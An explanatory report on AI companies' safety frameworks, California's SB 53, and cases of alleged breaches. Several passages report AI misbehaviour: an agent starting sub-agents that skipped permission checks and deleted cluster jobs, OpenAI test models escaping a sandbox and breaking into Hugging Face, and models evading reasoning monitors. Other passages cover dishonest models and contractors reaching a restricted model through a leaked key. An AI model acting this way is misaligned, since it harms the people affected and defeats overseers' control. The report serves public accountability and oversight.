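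Another incident came to light only because of the damage it did. An employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster, and old instructions led it to start further agents that skipped permission checks. One of them deleted a large number of jobs. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) explains that the company's monitoring did not cover these agents. Anthropic believes the deletion was a mistake but has no monitoring record to confirm this. According to the Office of Rep. Casar, Anthropic also searched old transcripts in July 2026 and discovered that some test systems had been online for months.

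### Commitments that outsiders found missing

Anthropic's early framework grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter protections at each higher level. In September 2023 the company promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, so it would know the next rules before it needed them. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the framework still did not define ASL-4.

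Anthropic replied that the 2023 version was outdated and that a revision in October 2024 had changed how the levels worked. It later added that the current framework did contain capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete countered that the original promise had also covered "warning sign evaluations", the tests that would show a model approaching a threshold.

If the October revision removed the promise, Anthropic did not breach its framework seven months later by releasing Opus 4. The summary of changes on Anthropic's website did not mention the removal, but a marked-up PDF linked from the same page did, as Obsolete acknowledged in a correction. In March 2025 Anthropic announced a weaker replacement, a promise to re-examine its thresholds whenever it moved to a new set of safeguards. Anyone who compared the documents could have found the change, so this was at most a mild case of quiet revision.

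Anthropic made another change on 14 May 2025, shortly before the release. Its ASL-3 security standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working under a state's control, but the new wording excluded sophisticated insiders in general. Anthropic publicly listed this as a minor revision, but relaxing a standard in the month it first applied raises the suspicion that the company could not meet the old one.

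The dispute over Mythos Preview in April 2026 was about a deadline. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), whenever the company publicly deployed a model significantly more capable than those in the latest Risk Report, it had to publish a discussion of that model's risks. If Anthropic determined that a model used only inside the company posed significant risks beyond those of its public models, it had 30 days to publish such a discussion. Anthropic published its discussion of Mythos Preview on 7 April, the day it announced the model.

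A post on the forum LessWrong, *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required*, argued that this was probably too late under the first rule, because launch partners such as Microsoft and Google had already been using the model for several weeks. Anthropic seemed to treat the wider April release, to more than 40 further organisations, as a public deployment, and the post found no principled reason to treat the earlier release differently. A comment under the post suggested that Anthropic might have prepared its documents for a general release that it later dropped, in which case they are weak evidence of how it classified the limited release.

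The second rule is harder to apply because its 30-day period started only when Anthropic determined that the model posed significant extra risks, and the framework set no deadline for deciding. Counted from the start of internal use on 24 February, the period would have ended in late March, but Anthropic published too late only if it made the determination before about 8 March. The company rated the risk "very low, but higher than for previous models", which could support a finding either way. A dated record of the decision would settle the matter, but only Anthropic could have one.

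The author thought that Anthropic had probably breached the first rule, that it was unclear whether it had breached the second, and that the episode mattered mainly because it suggested Anthropic might be unable to follow its own checklist. Anthropic does not appear to have answered the post. It reworded the rule in May, but in the July version the 30 days still start when Anthropic makes its own determination, and the section on timing still does not define a public deployment.

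### Why Anthropic stopped promising to pause

Version 3.0 also removed Anthropic's promise to pause if it could not provide the required safeguards. The company announced this openly, and Holden Karnofsky, who helped lead the change, explained his reasons at length. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) describes how the old thresholds affected the people assessing Anthropic's models. Karnofsky had helped develop the idea of such frameworks in 2023 and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025.

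Under the old framework, if Anthropic had declared that a model had crossed one of the next thresholds, it would have had to protect the model against state-backed hackers. Karnofsky saw no way to do that in time without pausing development, perhaps for years, or slowing it to a similar extent. He thought a pause would badly damage the company and achieve little while competitors carried on, so he felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities". He did not think Anthropic had made any unreasonable decisions, but he wanted to remove the pressure.

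Test results are often ambiguous enough for that pressure to matter. Anthropic describes a "zone of ambiguity" in biology, where its models pass most of the quick tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the results don't show that the risk is high either. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

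Karnofsky prefers public goals that are ambitious but achievable, and Risk Reports that trigger no automatic penalty when their conclusions are unwelcome. He cites Anthropic's work on its ASL-3 filters as evidence that a realistic goal can change what a company does. Building the filters required help from many departments with other priorities, and he believes the framework made those departments cooperate.

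Critics objected that other people had relied on the promise to pause. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by thezvi, quotes Evan Hubinger, a senior Anthropic employee, telling a sceptic that the conditions for pausing were "very clear". Oliver Habryka, another critic, recalled employees telling him more than a dozen times that the framework was binding. The framework had always allowed revisions, but Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for giving a firmer impression.

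Habryka still thought it was right to abandon an unworkable promise. The newsletter's author regretted losing the old commitments, but preferred an open announcement to a silent breach later. Both argued that Anthropic had benefited from the promise and should be held to account for breaking it.

The incentive Karnofsky describes is real, although he was arguing for the change and so had a reason to emphasise the pressure. A company that must stop work when it finds a dangerous ability has a strong reason not to find it. One answer is to remove the penalty, and another is to let someone else decide whether the model has crossed the threshold. In its recommendations for the industry, Anthropic says that third parties should ideally judge whether developers' safety arguments are adequate.

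Companies can still be tempted to move a threshold after they have dropped the promise to pause. In May 2026 Anthropic narrowed its threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. The old wording covered AI that could "significantly help" attackers, and the new wording requires AI to "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. Anthropic's models may well have met the old threshold. According to The Next Web, the August report acknowledged that the models might give relevant attackers significant help but concluded that they did not meet the new threshold.

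Anthropic says the new wording tracks the danger better, and it published a marked-up copy of the change. thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects leading AI companies to modify or work around a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to add protections when a model is obviously dangerous but technically below the threshold. If he is right, the published thresholds don't reliably predict when a company will act.

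### How outsiders reached Mythos Preview

In the Mythos access case, outsiders rather than Anthropic exceeded the limit. From 7 April 2026, the company restricted Mythos Preview to its own staff, 11 launch partners and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. A few contractors then used it without permission. They worked for data-labelling vendors, which supply people to rate and label material for AI training.

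The contractors exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform to obtain an API key, a code that lets software send requests to a model. The key gave them access to models outside their assigned work. This route stayed open for several weeks, and for about two of those weeks it gave access to Mythos Preview without the blocking filters for biology. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of receiving the outside tip and closed the route the same day. Nobody had taken the model's weights or reached customers' data.

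Bloomberg reported in April, two weeks after the launch, that outsiders had used Mythos through a contractor's environment. The timing and route match, so this was probably the same incident, although The Next Web does not say who sent the tip.

Anthropic responded within 90 minutes of learning about the unauthorised use of Mythos Preview, but the use had gone undetected for about two weeks, and Anthropic's own monitoring did not uncover it. Anthropic did not itself break its rule on who could use the model, but it was responsible for the controls that should have enforced that rule.

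Anthropic released a later model in two forms, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Anthropic, 2026). In August 2026, Fable 5 was open to anyone, while Mythos 5 was available only by invitation. Anthropic still separated Fable from Mythos in November, so the same two access tiers were probably in place in October. Anthropic also said in August that it had a more capable internal model it did not plan to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

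Fable and Mythos have the same weights, so the difference between the tiers depends on filters and credentials. Someone who obtains a working Mythos key can use the less restricted version without stealing the model.

### Matching active credentials against approved organisations

A developer can look for unauthorised access by comparing its list of approved organisations each day with a list of every credential that reached the restricted model. In an invented example, the developer has approved 50 organisations, and its servers recorded 212 credentials using the model yesterday.

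| Who the credentials belong to | Active credentials | Approved? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47 customers | 198 | Yes | In order |
| A bank | 5 | Yes | One key is in use at a subsidiary, so staff check whether the approval covers it |
| The developer's own staff | 6 | Yes, for internal work | In order |
| A data-labelling vendor | 3 | No | Alert |

Forty-nine outside organisations used the model: 48 approved customers and the vendor, which had no approval. Because the total is below the cap of 50, a count alone would miss the unapproved use, but matching the names reveals it. If staff acted on the alert the same day, the detection lag would be about a day, compared with about two weeks for Mythos Preview.

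The second list has to cover every route to the model. According to ai.rud.is, the contractors reached the model through the vendor environment, not the production API that customers use, so a daily report on customers' keys could have missed them completely. Taking the list from the machines that run the model is safer, because every request has to reach them.

The table would also count the vendor's use as internal if the vendor's platform used a key registered to the developer. The developer should therefore record which models each key is allowed to use and have its servers refuse requests for any other model. A key meant for rating an older model's answers would then fail the first time someone tried it on the restricted model.

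If a vendor needs the restricted model for its work, the developer should explicitly approve that vendor and record how many people can use each account, because one organisation on the list could represent thousands of workers.

Neither check would catch a thief using an approved customer's key for a model that customer was allowed to use. The developer would have to notice a change in behaviour, such as requests at unusual hours or sudden attempts to attack the customer's own systems. Anthropic says it caught several attacks through compromised accounts or keys only by looking across many requests over time, and it is moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days. Customers who chose Anthropic on the understanding that it would keep none of their data would lose that privacy. Matching credentials requires only the key, its owner, the model and the time of the request,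 not the text of any conversation.

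## OpenAI's safety frameworks and the California law that binds it to them

Only Anthropic could have checked the credentials used to access Mythos against the list of approved customers, because it held both records. But outsiders can compare a developer's written rules with what it publishes about each new model, and watchdog groups have accused xAI and OpenAI of breaking their own policies this way. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, so such an accusation now has legal weight. OpenAI says it complies, and most of its disputes with critics are about what a few phrases mean.

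### Comparing a policy with published test results

In the simplest case, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published a policy in August 2025 that it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time on the test, according to Gallagher's article *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which is based on research by the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog. AI Lab Watch, another watchdog, spotted the conflict in xAI's own documents, and The Information reported it around the end of September.

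xAI's defence was that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher mentions no such exception in the policy, and argues that losing control of a model is arguably a greater risk when it acts as an agent, as coding models often do. SB 53 was not yet in force, so xAI risked only its reputation. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%, just under the limit.

The watchdogs needed only the policy and the score to make this case, but such cases are harder to make when the published documents omit the important fact. Google has promised new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". In February 2026 it updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini model, which scored 84.6% on a test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. The Midas Project asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations. Google replied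 that the existing evaluations applied because Deep Think ran on the older model, and later said that further tests had confirmed it was safe.

A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro. The Midas Project suspects that Deep Think had already been running on this newer model, but it can't check what was on Google's servers or read the further tests.

Comparing documents also favours companies that publish little. By July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers that had publicly disclosed models escaping from containment, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Other developers may have had no such incidents or may have kept quiet about them.

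### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 applies to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Its strictest duties apply to "large frontier developers", which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text.

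A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The framework must cover thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment and the risks of internal use, among other subjects. But the company decides where to set the thresholds and which safeguards to promise.

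The company may also change its framework. If the change is material, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. If a developer relaxes a testing rule on 1 March and releases a model under the new rule on 10 March, it could wait until 31 March to publish the change. Until then, an outsider comparing the release with the old framework would see an apparent breach.

When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish a summary of the risk assessments it carried out under its framework, along with the results. It can do this in the system card. It may redact trade secrets and security details, but must explain the redactions where it safely can and keep the full version for five years. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, by default every three months.

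The law bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and, for large developers, about whether they follow their frameworks. A statement is exempt if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. If a developer honestly announces that it ran every required test and later finds that a contractor skipped one, the announcement might be exempt, but the skipped test could still be a violation.

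A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. There are four kinds:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens during an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour.

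If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. These reports are exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027, the office must publish an anonymised summary each year, so the public may learn that an incident happened without learning which company was responsible.

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. The penalty clause covers only large developers, although smaller frontier developers have some of the same duties. Before the bill passed, legislators cut the maximum penalty from $10 million, added the good-faith exemption and limited some kinds of incident to those that actually cause harm, according to the California State Assembly's analysis. The law also protects certain employees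 who report violations.

### GPT-5.3-Codex: did "High" require more safeguards?

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI published the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and the first dispute under the new law began within days. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI wrote in the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) that it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. But the model had passed the thresholds on all three hacking evaluations, so OpenAI could not rule out the High level and took a precautionary approach.

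OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment" of a model at this level. A misaligned model acts against its developer's intentions, for example by deceiving staff or sabotaging research. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the Midas Project alleged OpenAI had not put these safeguards in place. OpenAI did not publish its separate framework for meeting its legal duties until May, and the Midas Project treated the Preparedness Framework as legally binding.

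OpenAI replied that a model needs these safeguards only if it also has long-range autonomy, meaning it can carry out a long series of actions without human direction. It cited the framework's description of the risk, according to which a model that could bypass OpenAI's technical controls might, "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, also undermine its efforts to manage every other risk. OpenAI reads that phrase as a condition on the safeguards too. Its critics say the phrase only explains one of the dangers, and that the list of required safeguards contains no such condition.

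The critics have the better reading. The framework's entry on long-range autonomy already requires a misalignment report if a model is High or Critical in any area. The natural interpretation is that a model with both long-range autonomy and a High rating needs the report, so the separate cybersecurity requirement would add very little if it also depended on autonomy. OpenAI conceded that its wording was "ambiguous" and promised to clarify it in a later version. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that it did not look ambiguous to him.

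Even if OpenAI's reading is right, someone had to decide whether the model had long-range autonomy. The company admitted that it had no robust test for this. It relied on substitute tests and the judgement of its own experts, including the Safety Advisory Group. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that out, but it concluded from a lack of evidence of long-range autonomy that the extra safeguards weren't needed.

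OpenAI's system card makes it fairly clear that the safeguards were missing. The company had been monitoring its internal use of such models for five months, but not in real time, and it acknowledged that the monitoring would not be adequate for a formal safeguards report on internal deployment. If the critics are right about the wording, OpenAI probably broke its rule.

The press had reported the allegation by 10 February, five days after the system card came out. It surfaced quickly because OpenAI had published the rating and its reasons for not applying the safeguard. The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

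### Hugging Face: had a model reached "Critical"?

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped from an isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They included GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High, and a more capable unreleased model. Several safety specialists argued that at least one of the models had reached the Critical level (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has*).

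The dispute depended on the exact wording of the framework's two tests for that level. A model can qualify by building, on its own, working attacks that use unknown flaws "of all severity levels" against "many hardened real-world critical systems". It can also qualify by carrying out "novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets".

Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, thought the models had crossed the threshold on "a plain reading", because they worked independently over a weekend and combined several unknown flaws. But he accepted that "of all severity levels" might require something more serious, such as taking control of the core of an operating system. The word "many" also supports OpenAI's case, since an attack on one company doesn't show that a model could break into many well-defended systems. A single attack could satisfy the second definition, but people could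 still disagree about whether Hugging Face was "hardened" and the strategy "novel".

OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the threshold. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, the company said it had assessed Sol as High and could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, which had played no part in the intrusion. It gave no rating for the other, unreleased model that had taken part.

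If a model is rated Critical, OpenAI's framework commits the company to "halt further development" until it has "specified" suitable safeguards and security standards. After its announcement about Astra, OpenAI paused internal work on the model wherever that work did not yet meet stricter security rules, but allowed other work to continue.

The framework could be read as requiring OpenAI to stop all development of Astra until the new protections were working. OpenAI could reply that it only had to halt until it had "specified" them, and that it had done so. But the framework also requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development, so writing down a standard would not be enough. Settling the question would require knowing which Astra training runs and tests continued and what protections were in place for each, information that only OpenAI has.

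In the framework, OpenAI also said it expected to update the document before any model reached the Critical level. On 18 August, eleven days after the Astra announcement, the company was still rewriting it, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The delay was probably not a breach, because OpenAI had only said it expected to make the update, but the company was deciding how to handle a possibly Critical model under rules it had planned to replace first.

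Whether SB 53 required OpenAI to report the intrusion is also disputed. KQED reported that it did not, because the law covers only incidents that cause death, injury or catastrophic harm, and expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The text is less clear than that, because the exclusion applies only to a model that deceives its developer, and only if the evaluation was designed to elicit that behaviour. OpenAI was testing the models' hacking ability, and nobody had told them to escape.

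However, the incident was reportable only if it involved "deceptive techniques" against OpenAI and showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. Breaking out through a software flaw may not count as deception. An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities. If OpenAI also filed a report under SB 53, the law would keep that report out of public records.

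### The missing risk tiers

In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it identifies as the framework required by SB 53. The document also serves as a summary for European regulators. OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework was still the "foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

The newer framework covers four kinds of risk and rates how dangerous a model is in tiers from 1 to 3. In September the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times by releasing GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing their tiers. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that the system cards contained no tiers and no sections on the four risks. OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied with SB 53 and pointed to its published evaluations under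 the Preparedness Framework.

Some of the missing information is easy to work out from those evaluations:

| Risk | Tiers in the Governance Framework | What OpenAI published about Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Three | A Critical rating, whose definition almost exactly matches Tier 3 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Three | An assessment under the Preparedness Framework, whose High and Critical levels for biology and chemistry closely match Tiers 2 and 3 |
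| Harmful manipulation | None defined; OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" | No tier |
| Loss of control | Three, mostly "exploratory" | Test results on alignment and monitoring, but no tier |

The most important gap is therefore loss of control. A model reaches Tier 2 for this risk if it can do the work of a human expert on long, complex tasks and reliably evade detection, including by monitors that read its written reasoning. OpenAI reported that Astra-class models could evade those monitors under adversarial conditions, mostly when testers told them to. It also found Astra less likely than Sol to violate safety restrictions. Readers can compare these findings with the Tier 2 definition, but OpenAI has not published its own conclusion about whether the models meet it.

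It is less certain whether the company had to. It wrote that it reviews "the risk tiers for each systemic risk category" when deciding whether to accept a risk, which suggests that it assesses every model against them. It also wrote that it publishes details of its assessments when a model launches. But elsewhere it promised to use tiers only "where appropriate and practicable", and it never explicitly promised in the framework to publish them.

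SB 53 strengthens the Midas Project's case because it requires OpenAI to publish a summary of the results of any catastrophic-risk assessment done under its framework. If OpenAI assigned Astra a tier for loss of control, it arguably had to publish that tier. If OpenAI decided that assigning one was not practicable, it may have complied, but it should be able to show when and why it made that decision. If each of the three releases counted as one violation, the maximum penalty would be $3 million.

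The two frameworks also commit OpenAI to different things. The legal document repeats the definition of Critical under the name Tier 3 but leaves out the instruction to halt development. It does require OpenAI to add protections before deploying a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable, but a regulator would find it harder to prove that a risk was unacceptable than that development had not stopped.

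Gallagher makes a similar criticism of Anthropic, which published a separate and much less detailed document to comply with SB 53 shortly before the law took effect. That document defines risk tiers without tying them to binding safeguards, while Anthropic's fuller framework remains voluntary. Because SB 53 penalises companies for breaking their own rules, it gives them a reason to write vague ones. The policy analyst Dean Ball has argued that the law's flexibility is a strength, because the technology changes too fast for legislators to set good technical standards. Gallagher partly agrees, but would have an independent body write the standards, as one does for company accounts in the United States.

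### What OpenAI and the authorities did next

After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI stopped some research runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the two-week training pause and the new rules that followed. It also discloses that OpenAI's earlier monitoring had not covered every run in which a model used tools.

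The new monitoring covers all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as Sol. Detectors monitor the model's internal activity as it writes and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If a model appears to have crossed a critical security boundary, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that the alert is a false alarm. If they don't, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

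On 21 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had lobbied against the year before. The company wanted the law to require developers to monitor models during training and testing for serious incidents, such as breaking into computer systems, and to meet stricter cybersecurity rules. Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, argued that the cost of complying could create a "moat" protecting OpenAI from smaller competitors, but accepted that the protections might be necessary (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). OpenAI had warned in 2025 that small companies often could not absorb such costs.

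Federal and state authorities also began investigating. On 30 September the *Washington Post* reported that the FTC had opened a broad inquiry into safety practices at OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Xinhua's *U.S. regulator launches broad investigation into Anthropic, OpenAI over AI safety* (2026). The FTC had not disclosed the inquiry's scope, and an inquiry does not mean it will accuse either company of wrongdoing. The FTC can act against deceptive practices that affect consumers, so it might be able to act on a misleading safety promise even if SB 53 did not make that promise binding. It used similar powers against Facebook and Twitter.

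California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident in September, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. At the end of that month, his office served OpenAI with a subpoena (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). Investigators could use it to seek records that the Midas Project could not get from system cards.

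Bonta sued in mid-November. The California Department of Justice's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that the state also calls the company a "public nuisance". Public nuisance is a long-established legal claim over harm to the community. It does not require proof that a company broke its own framework, so a ruling on it could leave the arguments about "in conjunction with" and the missing tiers unresolved.

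### Two studies that scored companies' commitments

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made voluntary commitments to the White House on matters such as testing models and protecting their weights. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored each company's public disclosures against a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, while the average was just over half. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

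A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence meeting their criteria, not necessarily that the company left its weights unprotected. Companies have a good reason not to describe their security in detail, since thieves could use the information. But if neither publishes anything, a company with excellent security can get the same score as one with almost none.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed the quality of 12 companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in established industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered how companies identify, analyse and reduce risks, and how they assign responsibility for them. Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%; the median was 18%. According to the study, low scores may be natural in such a young field, because the older industries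 have had decades to develop their methods.

This second study scored what companies had written, so a company could do well in it and still ignore its own framework. xAI's specific limit on model dishonesty strengthens its framework on paper, but xAI released Grok Code Fast 1 with a dishonesty score well above that limit. A careful company could also score badly if its framework was short and vague.

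Neither study had access to the records that would show what happened inside a company, such as server logs, internal test results and dated approvals. When both studies came out in 2025, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons were not running on its contractors' traffic. The company had not yet discovered the gap, so its public documents could not have revealed it.

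## Employees who report a breach: the Google complaint and the OpenAI dismissals

Employees can see support tickets, server logs and approvals that never appear in a system card. A former Google employee used such records in a complaint to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices what companies tell investors. The employee alleged that Google had broken its own ban on weapons uses. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers around 1 October 2026 in a dispute over how they had handled sensitive information, but nobody has established that they had reported a breach. Whether the law protects employees depends largely on what they report and to whom.

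### How often employees expose fraud

The best-known figures on who exposes corporate misconduct cover fraud. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies, including Enron and WorldCom, between 1996 and 2004. They started from shareholders' lawsuits, removed the weak ones, and traced who had first exposed each fraud. The shares below exclude frauds that the companies revealed themselves.

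| Who exposed the fraud | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Employees | 17% |
| Journalists | 13% |
| Industry regulators | 13% |
| Auditors | 10% |
| The SEC | 7% |
| Others, such as financial analysts | About 40% |

Employees exposed more frauds than auditors or the SEC did. Money seems to have encouraged them. In healthcare, where employees who report fraud against the government can receive part of what it recovers, they exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. Of the employees whose names became public, 82% said that after reporting they lost their jobs, left under pressure or had their duties significantly changed.

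The study could count only frauds that someone discovered, so it can't show how many employees knew of a fraud and kept quiet. Its percentages may not apply to AI companies either. Investors who lose money in a fraud have a reason to investigate, but a broken safety promise may cause no losses until there is an accident. That leaves fewer outsiders looking for it, and an employee who reports it usually can't expect a reward.

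### The request to Google's support desk

In July 2024, someone using an Israel Defense Forces (IDF) e-mail address asked Google's cloud division to help its Gemini model identify objects such as drones, armoured vehicles and soldiers more reliably in aerial video, which the model sometimes failed to analyse properly. Support staff made suggestions and ran internal tests. After several messages, the sender reported that the problem had resolved itself. The Washington Post's *Google helped Israeli military contractor with AI, whistleblower alleges* (2026) gives this account, based on internal documents attached to the SEC complaint.

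At the time, Google's AI principles ruled out using its AI for weapons, or for surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". Google had adopted them in 2018, after employee protests led it not to renew a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage. The request involved much the same kind of work that had prompted the rule.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| July 2024 | Google's support staff answer the request |
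| February 2025 | Google removes its pledges on weapons and surveillance |
| August 2025 | A former employee files a complaint with the SEC |
| February 2026 | *The Washington Post* reports the complaint |

If this was a breach, it took about 19 months to become public. It is less clear when anyone at Google with the power to act learned of it. The complaint alleges that the sender copied in a Google employee who worked on the IDF's account, but that person may have had no authority over how Google applied its principles.

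Google told the *Post* that staff had answered the request with "standard, help desk information", as they would for any customer. It also said the account spent less than a couple of hundred dollars a month on AI products, "which makes any meaningful usage of AI impossible".

That last claim is overstated. According to the *Post*, Google's video-analysis service tracks objects free for the first 1,000 minutes and then charges 15 cents a minute, so $200 would pay for about 22 hours of footage on top of the free allowance. That wouldn't support a large military operation, but it would be enough to test whether the software could recognise soldiers from the air. Google's principles also made no exception for small amounts of use.

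The documents show that Google helped someone with a military address to analyse aerial video, but they don't establish what the video was for. The name on the request matches an employee of CloudEx, an Israeli technology company that the complaint alleges was an IDF contractor. Neither CloudEx nor the IDF answered the *Post*'s questions. The complaint also connects the footage to Israel's operations in Gaza, but cites no specific evidence. An army could use such software to choose targets, which would probably have violated the principles, or to watch for intruders near a base, which might not have.

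Google changed its principles in February 2025, saying it had to adapt to help democratically elected governments compete in AI. It explained the change publicly, and the old rule still applied to what its staff had done seven months earlier. But by the time the employee complained, Google no longer had a rule that the SEC or anyone else could press it to follow.

Microsoft faced a similar accusation in August 2025, when *The Guardian* reported that its cloud services stored data from mass surveillance of Palestinians' phone calls. Microsoft opened an inquiry, and in September it cut off a unit of Israel's defence ministry from some services. Microsoft's terms of service prohibited mass surveillance of civilians, so the company could enforce the limit against the customer directly.

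### Why a securities regulator

No American agency was responsible for enforcing Google's AI principles, but the SEC can act when a company misleads investors about something important. According to the *Post*, Google had included the principles in its federal filings. The former employee therefore argued that Google had acted contrary to what it told investors, which would violate securities law even if helping the IDF was legal.

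Frances Haugen had also taken Facebook's internal documents to the SEC. The agency accepts confidential complaints, and federal law bars employers from retaliating against people who report suspected securities violations to it. The SEC can also pay a whistleblower 10% to 30% of the money it collects if the penalties exceed $1 million. Nothing suggests that the former Google employee wanted a reward. The employee told the *Post* that Google's ethics reviews were "robust" on other projects and that the company should answer for a "double standard" over Israel and Gaza.

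A false statement breaks securities law only if it is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would consider it important. The support request came from an account spending $200 a month, which is trivial next to Google's revenue, and this weakens the former employee's case. The case would be stronger if the request was one of many, or if investors cared about the reputational damage from secret military work. A regulator could check for similar requests by searching Google's support records for other military customers.

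The SEC would not comment on the complaint. Anyone can file one, and the agency doesn't have to investigate. The former employee spoke to the *Post* anonymously, citing fear of retaliation. Google had dismissed more than 50 workers in April 2024, according to a group representing them, after some staged sit-ins over its work for Israel. Those workers were protesting openly, not reporting a breach, but the dismissals may have made other employees more cautious.

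### Why OpenAI says it dismissed three researchers

The three researchers were Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face intrusion, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator OpenAI had asked to examine it. Wang helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough.

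When *The Wall Street Journal* reported the dismissals on 1 October, OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". It later described a pattern of misconduct but did not give specific reasons (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). OpenAI told NPR that each had violated its policies more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group (NPR, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). OpenAI also called their conduct a "breach of trust" and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

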